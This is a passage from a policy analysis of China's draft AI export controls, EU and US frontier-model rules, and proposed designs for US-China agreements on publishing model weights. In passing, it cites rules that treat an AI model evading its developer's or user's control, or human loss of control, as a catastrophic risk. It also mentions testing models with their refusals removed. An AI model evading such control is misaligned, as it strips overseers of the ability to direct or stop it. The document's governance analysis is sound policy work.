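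The Interim Measures also don't expressly require a developer to file before posting a model's weights online for people outside China to download. The Chinese government has turned to export law to regulate such releases.

### What Announcement 48 would control

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry published draft export controls as Announcement 48 (商务部, 2026). The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that recent additions to the catalogue had mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where other countries depend on China.

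The most important entry for published models covers the "core technology" of large models, including weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), underlying source code, architecture design, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model falls under the entry if it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or has capability at a "global leading level".

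A note to the draft defines the last of these as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations. The ranking can be based on overall performance, a specialised skill, how often people use the model, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often differ.

This could make the ranking test very broad. No Chinese model was in Arena's top ten in mid-November, but Chinese models process a large share of the text on OpenRouter, so a fairly small one could qualify through popularity alone. A developer could also bring its model under the controls by making it one of the ten safest. The test has an advantage over a fixed number because it adjusts as models improve. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced.

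Six of the 23 AI entries are prohibitions, with no licence available. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), they include software that uses AI to write malicious code and hide it from security tools, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include high-performance agents for such sensitive settings. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would only need a licence, presumably because defenders use it too.

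It is unclear how the prohibition would apply to a general-purpose model that can also write malicious code. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), Jincheng Tongda & Neal interprets the draft to mean that officials may consider whether a system is specially or mainly meant for a sensitive use, which would exempt most general-purpose models. But Tencent and Moonshot both weakened the hacking abilities of new models that autumn, so developers may not want to rely on this interpretation.

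### Is "important data" a separate test?

Reports differ on how the draft treats models trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would restrict models that were trained on important data and also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal interprets training on important data as a separate ground for requiring a licence.

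The announcement doesn't mention important data, because the technical criteria are in an annex. The law firm's much more detailed account of that annex makes sense only if the tests are separate. It describes an exclusion for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, provided the data did not substantially improve core research abilities in its field, the developer took necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. Another exclusion covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources.

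The firm adds that a developer who qualifies for one of these exclusions may still need a licence under the entry on core technology. This suggests that meeting either condition is enough for a model to be restricted. ChinaTalk also lists the compute, size and ranking tests without any condition about data. Kimi K3 would therefore meet the criteria even if Moonshot had used no important data.

Unlike the size test, the data rules address the risk that a buyer might extract secrets from a model, so they could cover a small medical or mapping model that would not appear in any ranking. A model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category, and offered as a service could not leave China under any licence. The 0.1 percent limit on important data could still allow a large amount. If officials count in tokens, a developer training on 36 trillion tokens could use 36 billion tokens of important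 data and stay within the limit.

### Hosted access and open-source releases

A foreigner who uses a Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface would not be receiving an export. China's Ministry of Commerce explained this in a Q&A that the technology news site IT之家 reprinted as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. They also exclude lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, although the ministry has not said how light these must be.

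Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, even if the Chinese developer owned the servers and let no one else see the weights. A developer that met both of those conditions could use a simplified procedure such as automatic licensing, which the ministry describes as close to being able to export as soon as the developer applies.

The ministry explains that the controls don't cover technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers. However, it counts releasing AI technology as open source as an export that qualifies for automatic licensing. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, so they are already public and outside the controls. If it finishes a successor with three trillion parameters after the rule takes effect, it will apparently need an automatic licence to publish the weights, because they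 will still be private.

Legally, this would be a publication licence for the largest Chinese models, though the ministry plans to grant it almost without question. Developers would lose very little as long as the ministry kept to that plan. But officials would learn of releases in advance, and to stop one they would only need to withdraw the simplified procedure.

The exclusion for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish early. ChinaTalk points out that a company with a model above the thresholds can avoid the licence by publishing the model before the rule is final. The exclusion would not cover anything the company did not publish. For example, Moonshot could share K3's published weights freely, but it might need a licence to give a foreign partner the training code or an unpublished checkpoint.

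### The registration duty and the state of the draft

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部) before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way on that date. They must register if they transfer ownership abroad, license technology for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control, or if the ministry tells them to. On the form, they must state who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, its purpose and its value.

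ChinaTalk connects the rule on changes of ownership to the case of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new catalogue, they could treat a similar sale as a technology export.

It is unclear whether a developer must register before publishing weights. A licence that lets anyone in the world use a model is arguably a licence for use abroad, but a public download has no single recipient to name on the form. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. According to IT之家's copy of the ministry's answers, companies judge for themselves whether they are covered, and Akin considers the scope of the duty unsettled.

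The licensing rules do not appear to be final. Comments closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, still expected the ministries to settle the scope after the comment period, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, described them as a proposal. Either firm may have written its text before those dates. Until a revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register these exports but don't need the proposed licences.

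### Human control in Chinese policy

The Commerce Ministry gives keeping AI "under human control" as one reason for restricting exports of technology that writes malicious code. It worries that terrorists or other malicious groups could obtain it. An export licence can help prevent that, but it doesn't make a system obey its operator or shut down when told to.

The Chinese word *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", can describe either a technology that has spread beyond the people who were supposed to have it or a machine that no longer follows their instructions. The ministry lists *shikong* next to improper spread in its answers, so it seems to regard them as separate risks. The licensing rules deal mainly with spread.

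China addresses the behaviour of AI systems more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in 2024. The framework, now at version 3.0, is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its principles and called for people to keep the final say over AI systems. It also warned that flaws in an open model can pass into systems built on it, and that criminals can retrain such models. The framework shows that Chinese experts take these dangers seriously, but developers have much stronger reasons to follow the service rules, which they must meet before launching a public service.

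### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a product. A developer's duties begin when it places the model on the European market, for example by offering it as a public download. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

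Developers who publish under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide the documentation for regulators or the information for other companies, but they must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or demand separate commercial terms for certain uses. Moonshot requires some companies that sell access to K3 to sign a separate agreement, so K3 probably wouldn't qualify.

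The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its size, test results and number of users.

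The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to both open-weight and closed models. The duty to reduce risks could keep some weights private, because a developer may have no adequate safeguards that work on a published copy. The NSA's recommendations under the American AI Security Act might have a similar effect.

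Developers can publish a model in the European Union without waiting for the European Commission's approval, so the EU's rules are not a publication licence. But the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies that adapt someone else's model usually don't take on the developer's duties. Under the EU guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate the compute used to train it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Most fine-tuning takes far less than that, so a European start-up could adapt a large Chinese model without having to assess its systemic risks.

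The EU also has rules on whether people can direct and stop a system. Its AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, including a way to interrupt the system safely. For the largest models, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation.

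### The United States

In June 2026, the US government controlled access much more tightly than the Chinese draft would. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to both AI models and providing access to them. Under the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, a French user who typed a question into Fable 5 needed to be covered by a licence, whereas Announcement 48 would not require one for a French user of Moonshot's hosted service. On published weights, the Chinese draft would be stricter than the Biden administration's 2025 rule, which exempted them completely. The draft would require a licence for the largest new releases, even if only an automatic one.

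This doesn't mean that one government is stricter overall. The American letter concerned two particular models and lasted eighteen days, while the Chinese catalogue would be a standing rule with public thresholds. The two governments are also protecting different things. American officials feared that foreigners would use Anthropic's models to find software flaws. Chinese officials worry about misuse too, but much of their draft protects know-how, and a customer who only sends questions to a model learns little about how to build one. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) finds the same approach in the draft's biotechnology rules, which separate a reusable platform from the products that companies make with it.

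California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has the clearest compute and revenue thresholds of any binding American rule. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not let the state block a model's publication.

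The federal FRONTIER Act would use the same compute threshold. The Chinese thresholds and the EU's 10²⁵ presumption don't depend on revenue, so they can also cover developers that earn little because they give their models away.

### How a model can be large in Beijing and small in California

According to ChinaTalk, only four Chinese models since mid-2024 have at least two trillion parameters, and no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October 2026. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of that threshold.

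These models are large but cheap to train because, like Qwen3, they use only a small share of their parameters on each token. In this design, called *mixture of experts*, the developer divides much of the network into smaller parts, the "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. Chinese developers have good reason to build models this way because they have fewer advanced chips than their American competitors.

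One of the four, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has its dimensions in its name: 2.4 trillion parameters in total, with 95 billion active at a time. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, about as many as the earlier Qwen3. The rule of thumb for compute then gives

C ≈ 6 × (9.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is close to ChinaTalk's figure for the largest Chinese runs. The model would exceed Beijing's size threshold and the EU's compute threshold but reach only about a fifth of California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach that level.

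The same calculation works for Kimi K3, which had more parameters than any other open model when Moonshot released it, according to 人民网's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). With 36 trillion tokens of training text, K3 would cross the European threshold if it used 46 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, or less than 2 percent. It would have to use about 463 billion, or 17 percent, to cross the American threshold of 10²⁶, and recent Chinese models of this kind use much smaller shares. K3 is therefore probably near the European threshold and far below the American one.

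A parameter threshold, by contrast, can miss a smaller model trained with a lot of compute. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on 45 trillion tokens, but it has only a fifth of the parameters that Beijing's size test requires. The Chinese draft would still cover it, because a model has to meet only one of its tests. Developers can also keep a model just below the threshold, at 1.9 trillion parameters for example, though the controls would still apply if the model ranked in the top ten.

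Even a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is too high to cover some closed American models. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 comes to roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make it subject to the EU's systemic-risk rules but not to SB 53.

### Three models under five sets of rules

The table applies the rules to Kimi K3, France's Mistral Large 4, and a hypothetical closed model that a large American company trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It assumes Mistral published its model's weights under a free licence. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the Chinese catalogue is still a draft.

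| Rules | Kimi K3 | Mistral Large 4 | Closed American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese service rules | Whoever offers it to the Chinese public must file or register | The same | The same, and regulators can block a non-compliant service from abroad |
| Chinese draft catalogue | Passes the size test, but the published weights are exempt; unpublished core technology would need a licence | Not covered, since it isn't leaving China | Not covered, for the same reason |
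| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties if above 10²⁵ FLOP, otherwise the ordinary duties | Systemic-risk duties if above 10²⁵ FLOP, otherwise the open-source exemption | Systemic-risk duties |
| California's SB 53 | Probably below the threshold | Probably below the threshold | Covered, with extra duties above $500M revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably below the threshold | Probably below the threshold | Covered, including emergency orders |

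Mistral's position in Europe depends on how much compute it used for training. Its previous large model, Mistral Large 3, uses 41 billion parameters per token. Training a model with that many active parameters on about 41 trillion tokens takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, so a modestly bigger successor could easily pass it. The American threshold is ten times higher.

The developer of the closed American model has the most duties under the EU and American rules, although nobody can download the model. Publishing the weights would change very little in that column. The EU would still expect the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, California would still require a report, and the FRONTIER Act would still allow emergency orders. None of these rules would require the developer to get permission before publishing. Of the rules in the table, only the Chinese draft would require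 permission, and it applies only to technology leaving China.

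## Why are reciprocal commitments hard to secure, and what designs have been proposed?

No government is publicly known to have promised another that it will stop its developers from publishing model weights. The United States and China reached three understandings about AI between July and November 2026, but none limits publication, and one encourages it.

### What governments have agreed

On 23 July ministers from the 21 economies of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, signed a statement in Chengdu supporting open-source AI with "strong security assurance". Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, called it the first APEC statement on AI to secure ministerial cooperation on open source, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The analyst Wei Sun thought the phrase would help governments that are nervous about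 open models but willing to test them. The phrase could also justify testing models before release. But APEC commitments are voluntary, and France, where Mistral is based, isn't a member.

The two governments came closer to the subject in May, when Trump visited Xi in Beijing. According to The Wire China, American media reported that the agenda included the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. The talks that followed turned to AI incidents instead. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to such incidents on 20 September, in talks that left out chip export controls. By the end of Xi's state visit that week, the two sides had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

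The channel's value depends on details that the two governments have not published. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wanted to know whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. If a Chinese company published a model that could automate serious cyberattacks, it is unclear whether Beijing would have to report it, because nothing would have gone wrong yet.

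Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Nine days later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding concerns whether people direct military AI, so both armies could keep to it while developers in both countries published every model they made.

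Officials planned another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system, which would bear directly on publication. No public account of the talks seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

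### Unequal positions

If both countries banned the publication of frontier weights, China would lose more business than the United States. The best American models are already closed, while Chinese companies publish most of theirs and have built their foreign business on doing so. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, scored 57 on one widely used index, three points below the best closed American model, according to Rogin and Frankel in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. At the time, Chinese models handled close to 60 percent of the text on OpenRouter, nearly three times their share in January. China would give up much of that usage, while the United States would give up the smaller open-weight business of companies such as Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab.

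China also has strategic reasons to keep publishing. Open weights are a hedge against American chip controls, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, and they support Chinese chipmakers and spread Chinese technical standards in poorer countries. Customers who download a model supply the computing power to run it, which helps a developer that is short of chips. The tighter American chip controls are, the more China would lose by giving up publication.

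The United States could make up the difference by offering something else, most obviously chips. But the September talks left chip controls out, and on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. A China Daily editorial had complained on 12 November that Washington was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

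American safety proposals often include measures to preserve the American lead. The analyst Poe Zhao pointed out to The Indian Express that Amodei's September essay on slowing development also called for blocking chip sales to China and restricting distillation. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal partly by its competitive effects. When a reporter asked about the essay, China's Foreign Ministry objected to "threat narratives" and did not comment on any particular way of slowing down.

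If American companies keep publishing stronger models, the positions may become more equal. Washington would then have more to offer in a deal, but more American companies would have a reason to oppose one. Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on China, already wants the United States to lead in open models.

### Thresholds and words that do not match

The two governments would also have to agree on which models a deal covers. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover some closed American models and probably no Chinese model released by October 2026, while Beijing's draft test of two trillion parameters would cover several Chinese models. Each side could therefore propose a threshold that it calls neutral but that binds mainly the other side's companies. A compromise at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover far more models from both countries and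 so meet more resistance from developers.

Differences in wording also make reciprocal commitments harder to secure. The White House announced in September that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement kept "AI". According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent described a narrower agreement about military decisions. If Chinese officials think they endorsed a broad principle that also covers the spread of models, and American officials think they endorsed a rule for military decisions, the two sides may later disagree about whether releasing a model breaks the agreement.

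### Can either government keep a promise?

An American president can promise China little about publication. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can end it. Stopping a domestic developer from publishing would probably also require a new statute, which the developer could challenge under the First Amendment.

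American policy has also changed quickly. The Biden administration's export rule on closed weights lasted four months before the Trump administration announced its withdrawal. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, which the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox* takes as a sign of a broader shift away from restriction. Eleven months later his administration was tightening access again. Its departments did not always agree, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder which one's promises count. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent had publicly faulted the Commerce Department for failing to blacklist a company, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the Commerce Department's new rule on remote access.

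China's leaders can restrict their companies much faster, but they can also change course more easily without domestic objections. For example, ministry officials could withdraw or restore the proposed automatic licence for open-source releases at will. Beijing's intentions are also hard to read. On 17 July Xi called for the world to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, with options as severe as barring public release, as CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) recounts.

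CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department arms-control expert, favours talks but says Beijing is unlikely to make or keep strong commitments on AI safety. That view gets some support from a 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage. Chinese intrusions fell for a while, though they had started falling before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

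Some understandings outlast a president. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), and two years later Xi and Trump reached a similar but broader understanding. But neither country wanted to let a machine launch its missiles in the first place, so these understandings are little evidence of whether either would keep a promise that lost its companies customers.

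### Countries that want open weights

Many governments outside the United States and China want more open models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index, compiled with Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon, of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside those two countries. Fifty of the projects are language models, and developers have disclosed how they build 40 of them. Seventeen are built from scratch, 19 are built on an existing open-weight model, and four combine both approaches, so 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on weights that someone else published.

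Developers outside China often build on Chinese open models. Rakuten built a model on DeepSeek V3 with help from a Japanese government programme, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

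The American export controls of June 2026 gave these governments another reason to want their own model files. At a panel that month, the researcher Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the wish for national control over AI as a once-niche concern that is now a widely shared priority.

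Chinese weights don't give a country complete independence. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted them uncritically. Lawfare compares them to the cheap Chinese telecoms equipment of twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on its supplier, and it took years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to recover some bargaining power. A supplier can't switch off a downloaded model as it could a telephone network, but it can stop publishing successors.

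Beijing's draft export controls made that risk concrete. Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS in October 2026, considers what the draft means for AI sovereignty and interprets it as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. Shivam reported that Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen face uncertainty about future releases.

These countries would see a deal between the United States and China to withhold their best model weights as two suppliers agreeing to limit supply, so they would have reason to oppose it and, if they could, to undercut it. The deal could work only until the best developer outside it caught up. If Mistral were a year behind, for example, the two governments would gain about a year, even if they restrained their own companies perfectly. They could gain more time by persuading France to join, but France would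 want something in return, perhaps a guarantee that its access to hosted models would not be cut off suddenly.

### What outsiders can check

Publication is unusually easy to monitor. Anyone can download a published model, confirm that their copy matches everyone else's, and test it thoroughly, including with its refusals removed. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, consider this the main reason to begin cooperation on open-weight models, because neither country has to trust the other or let inspectors into its data centres. Inspection can also show which model another was built from. For example, configuration files showed that Rakuten's model was derived from DeepSeek's.

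An agreement based on test scores or size would be easier to check than one based on compute. Anyone with a model's files can count its parameters and check it against Beijing's size test. But estimating training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which only the developer knows for certain. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 36 trillion tokens would mean about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, while 170 trillion would mean 1.02 × 10²⁶, just above the American threshold. Someone who had only the weights would struggle to prove which figure was true.

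Before a model's weights are published, foreign officials can learn about it only from the developer, a hosted version or their spies. Suppose the American and Chinese governments both promised to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. American testers could discover that Chinese testers had missed something, or had not tried very hard, but only after the weights were public, when the discovery would be much less useful.

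If thieves share a leaked model privately, inspectors can't examine it. If the files appear on a public file-sharing site, anyone can test them, but it may be impossible to establish who uploaded them. A government that wanted a model to spread could therefore let an employee upload it and then blame hackers.

An agreement on publication would also not cover models that nobody intends to publish. Anthropic warned in its July statement that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. China or the United States could keep every promise about open weights and still have a secret military model.

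### Shared standards for open-weight models

Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group, advised by leading developers in both countries. If that went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and eventually agree on capabilities that no model, open or closed, should have. Both governments have already begun similar work separately. In 2025 China's internet regulator urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more carefully, and a Chinese think tank with government links tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI tests Chinese models.

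This design deals best with mismatched thresholds. The two sides could test the same files and compare scores even if they disagreed about what score was too high. It also would not require either government to bind its successors, and third countries could use the results.

Standards would be much less useful for preventing a dangerous release, because the inspection that makes them trustworthy happens after release. Earlier testing is possible through a hosted service, as with Kimi K3, but is more limited. Secrecy is another difficulty, because good tests of hacking or biology reveal what the testers consider dangerous, and the American hacking benchmarks are classified. Each government might have to run its own secret tests and share only the scores.

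Loke and Casper acknowledge that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. For example, the US Commerce Secretary presented CAISI's first comparison with DeepSeek as proof of American dominance. A Chinese official who read that would hesitate to help design the next test.

### Testing in exchange for market access

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that a neutral technical body set standards for reducing the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model, open or closed, against these standards and certify those that passed. The United States would require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models had a certificate before hosting them. China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

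MacCarthy assumes that the United States and China are moving towards banning each other's models, and that both would suffer. Perplexity and the legal services company Harvey use Chinese models, while Chinese researchers use American ones through foreign proxies, which the authorities have tolerated. Certification would let that trade continue. It would also help with the two countries' unequal positions, because Chinese developers would get secure access to American customers, which they value, and Washington could offer this without selling China any chips.

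Third countries might also prefer certified models to having none. MacCarthy doubts that Washington could persuade them to boycott Chinese models, now that they have seen American ones become unavailable overnight.

Under the scheme, the White House would be asking Moonshot to do something it doesn't ask of Nvidia, because it exempted open-weight models from its voluntary tests in the August 2026 framework. The choice of test would also be contentious, because a test that assumes users will remove refusals is harder for open models to pass, and most of the capable ones are Chinese. Hosting checks would miss Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, where a determined user could download an uncertified model.

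MacCarthy hoped participants in the first talks would simply share information about risks and how to assess them. The dialogue that began in September has a similar purpose, so his first step may be under way. A neutral standards body with authority in both countries is much further off. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

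### Pressure

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, are more willing to use threats. They argue that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

For publication, the threat would presumably be to restrict China's access to chips or computing unless it restrained its developers from releasing open weights. Such a threat works only if China expects relief when it agrees. At present it has little reason to, because the administration restricts chips for other reasons and keeps chip controls out of the AI talks. An offer to relax an existing control might persuade Chinese officials more than a threat to add another.

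The pressure may also be weakening. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to build their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Pressure could also backfire, because if China has fewer chips, it has more need of foreign customers who run Chinese models on their own hardware. And pressure would not settle which models a deal covers or whether the next American president would honour the deal.

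The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested a more modest start to the September dialogue, with the two governments defining urgent safety concerns, sharing research and exploring a joint slowdown.

### Commitments that wait for a match

A government can also make its promise conditional on what the other side does. For example, each country could pass a law against publishing frontier weights that takes effect only when the other has an equivalent law. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between publication and restraint, a country that passes the law gets 3 if the other does too and 1 if it doesn't, while a country that refuses gets 1 either way, so passing the law can't leave it worse off. The same is true in the stag hunt, where the payoffs are 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 1.

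The temptation to cheat comes back once both laws are in force, because a country that publishes while the other holds back gets 4. Suppose the other country responds one period later by publishing too, and both get 1 from then on. If a country values each period at δ times the one before, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. The period is however long the other side needs to respond. Since anyone can see a publication within hours, that could be a few weeks, and few governments care only a third as much about next month as about this one. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the fact that a cheat's model stays public for good. They do suggest that an agreement on publication would be sturdier than one on something easier to hide.

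American law has contained a commitment of this kind. In 1992 Congress barred nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the ban, but the United States chose not to test in response. An equivalent law on AI could forbid developers to publish a model more capable than the best foreign open-weight model. It would answer the complaint that a ban hands customers to China, because American companies could always match what was already available. If China adopted the same rule, neither country's developers could publish a model better than the best one already published until a developer in a third country did.

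That rule would need a measure of capability that both sides accepted, which brings back the problem of thresholds. It would also fail if it required matching commitments from too many countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and it has never entered into force.

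### Notice and expiry dates

A less demanding design is advance notice. Each government would tell the other, say, thirty days before a domestic developer published weights above an agreed level, and might arrange hosted access for testing. No one would have to withhold weights permanently. Defenders would have time to fix software, and surprising results could be reported through the incident channel before the weights were public. A similar agreement between Washington and Moscow has required at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches since 1988.

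China is closer to being able to give such notice. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no earlier revision of the catalogue included a registration duty like the one in Announcement 48. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The proposed automatic licence would tell officials in advance about the largest open-source releases. American officials have no comparable source of information on open models, so Congress would probably have to create one. A short notice period should be easier to defend in court than a ban, though a developer might still call it a prior restraint.

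Giving notice also creates risks for the developer. Rivals could learn of a launch a month early, and foreign testers might use their access to copy the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights eleven days after it began hosting the model, so some delay is commercially tolerable, but a month is nearly three times as long.

An expiry date makes a restriction less risky to try, because a government that gets nothing in return can let it lapse, but it doesn't guarantee that other countries will reciprocate. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing until the end of the year and offered to extend the moratorium if the United States joined. Mikhail Gorbachev extended it several times, but the United States kept testing, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. An expiring ban on publication would have another weakness, since a developer with a finished model could wait for the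 ban to end. If the ban lasted a year, a developer that finished a model ten months in would have to wait only two more months.

### Coordination without a common decision

Governments can coordinate export controls while keeping the final decision for themselves, as they do under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members, which include the United States, Russia and most of Europe but not China, agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies. Each writes its own export rules and decides on its own licences. Members tell one another about certain refusals, and a member that approves a sale another has recently refused is supposed to report it. But one country's refusal doesn't oblige anyone else to refuse. Under COCOM, the Western group that Wassenaar replaced after the Cold War, a single member could veto another's export.

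The Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on hacking tools are the closest precedent for controlling dangerous AI models. In December 2013 its members agreed to control systems for creating and operating "intrusion software". The European Union applied the controls about a year later. In the United States, a 2015 draft rule alarmed security researchers, who feared they would need licences to share information about flaws. American officials went back to the group, which added exceptions in 2017 for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect only in 2022. Members decide for themselves whether to grant licences, which also led to lenient decisions. Italy, for example, gave the surveillance company Hacking Team a licence covering dozens of countries, then revoked it in 2016.

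The members gained a common vocabulary, regular exchanges of information and a rule that improved after experts complained, but their restrictions were neither prompt nor uniform. That would be a serious defect for published weights, because a single lenient member could release a model to everyone.

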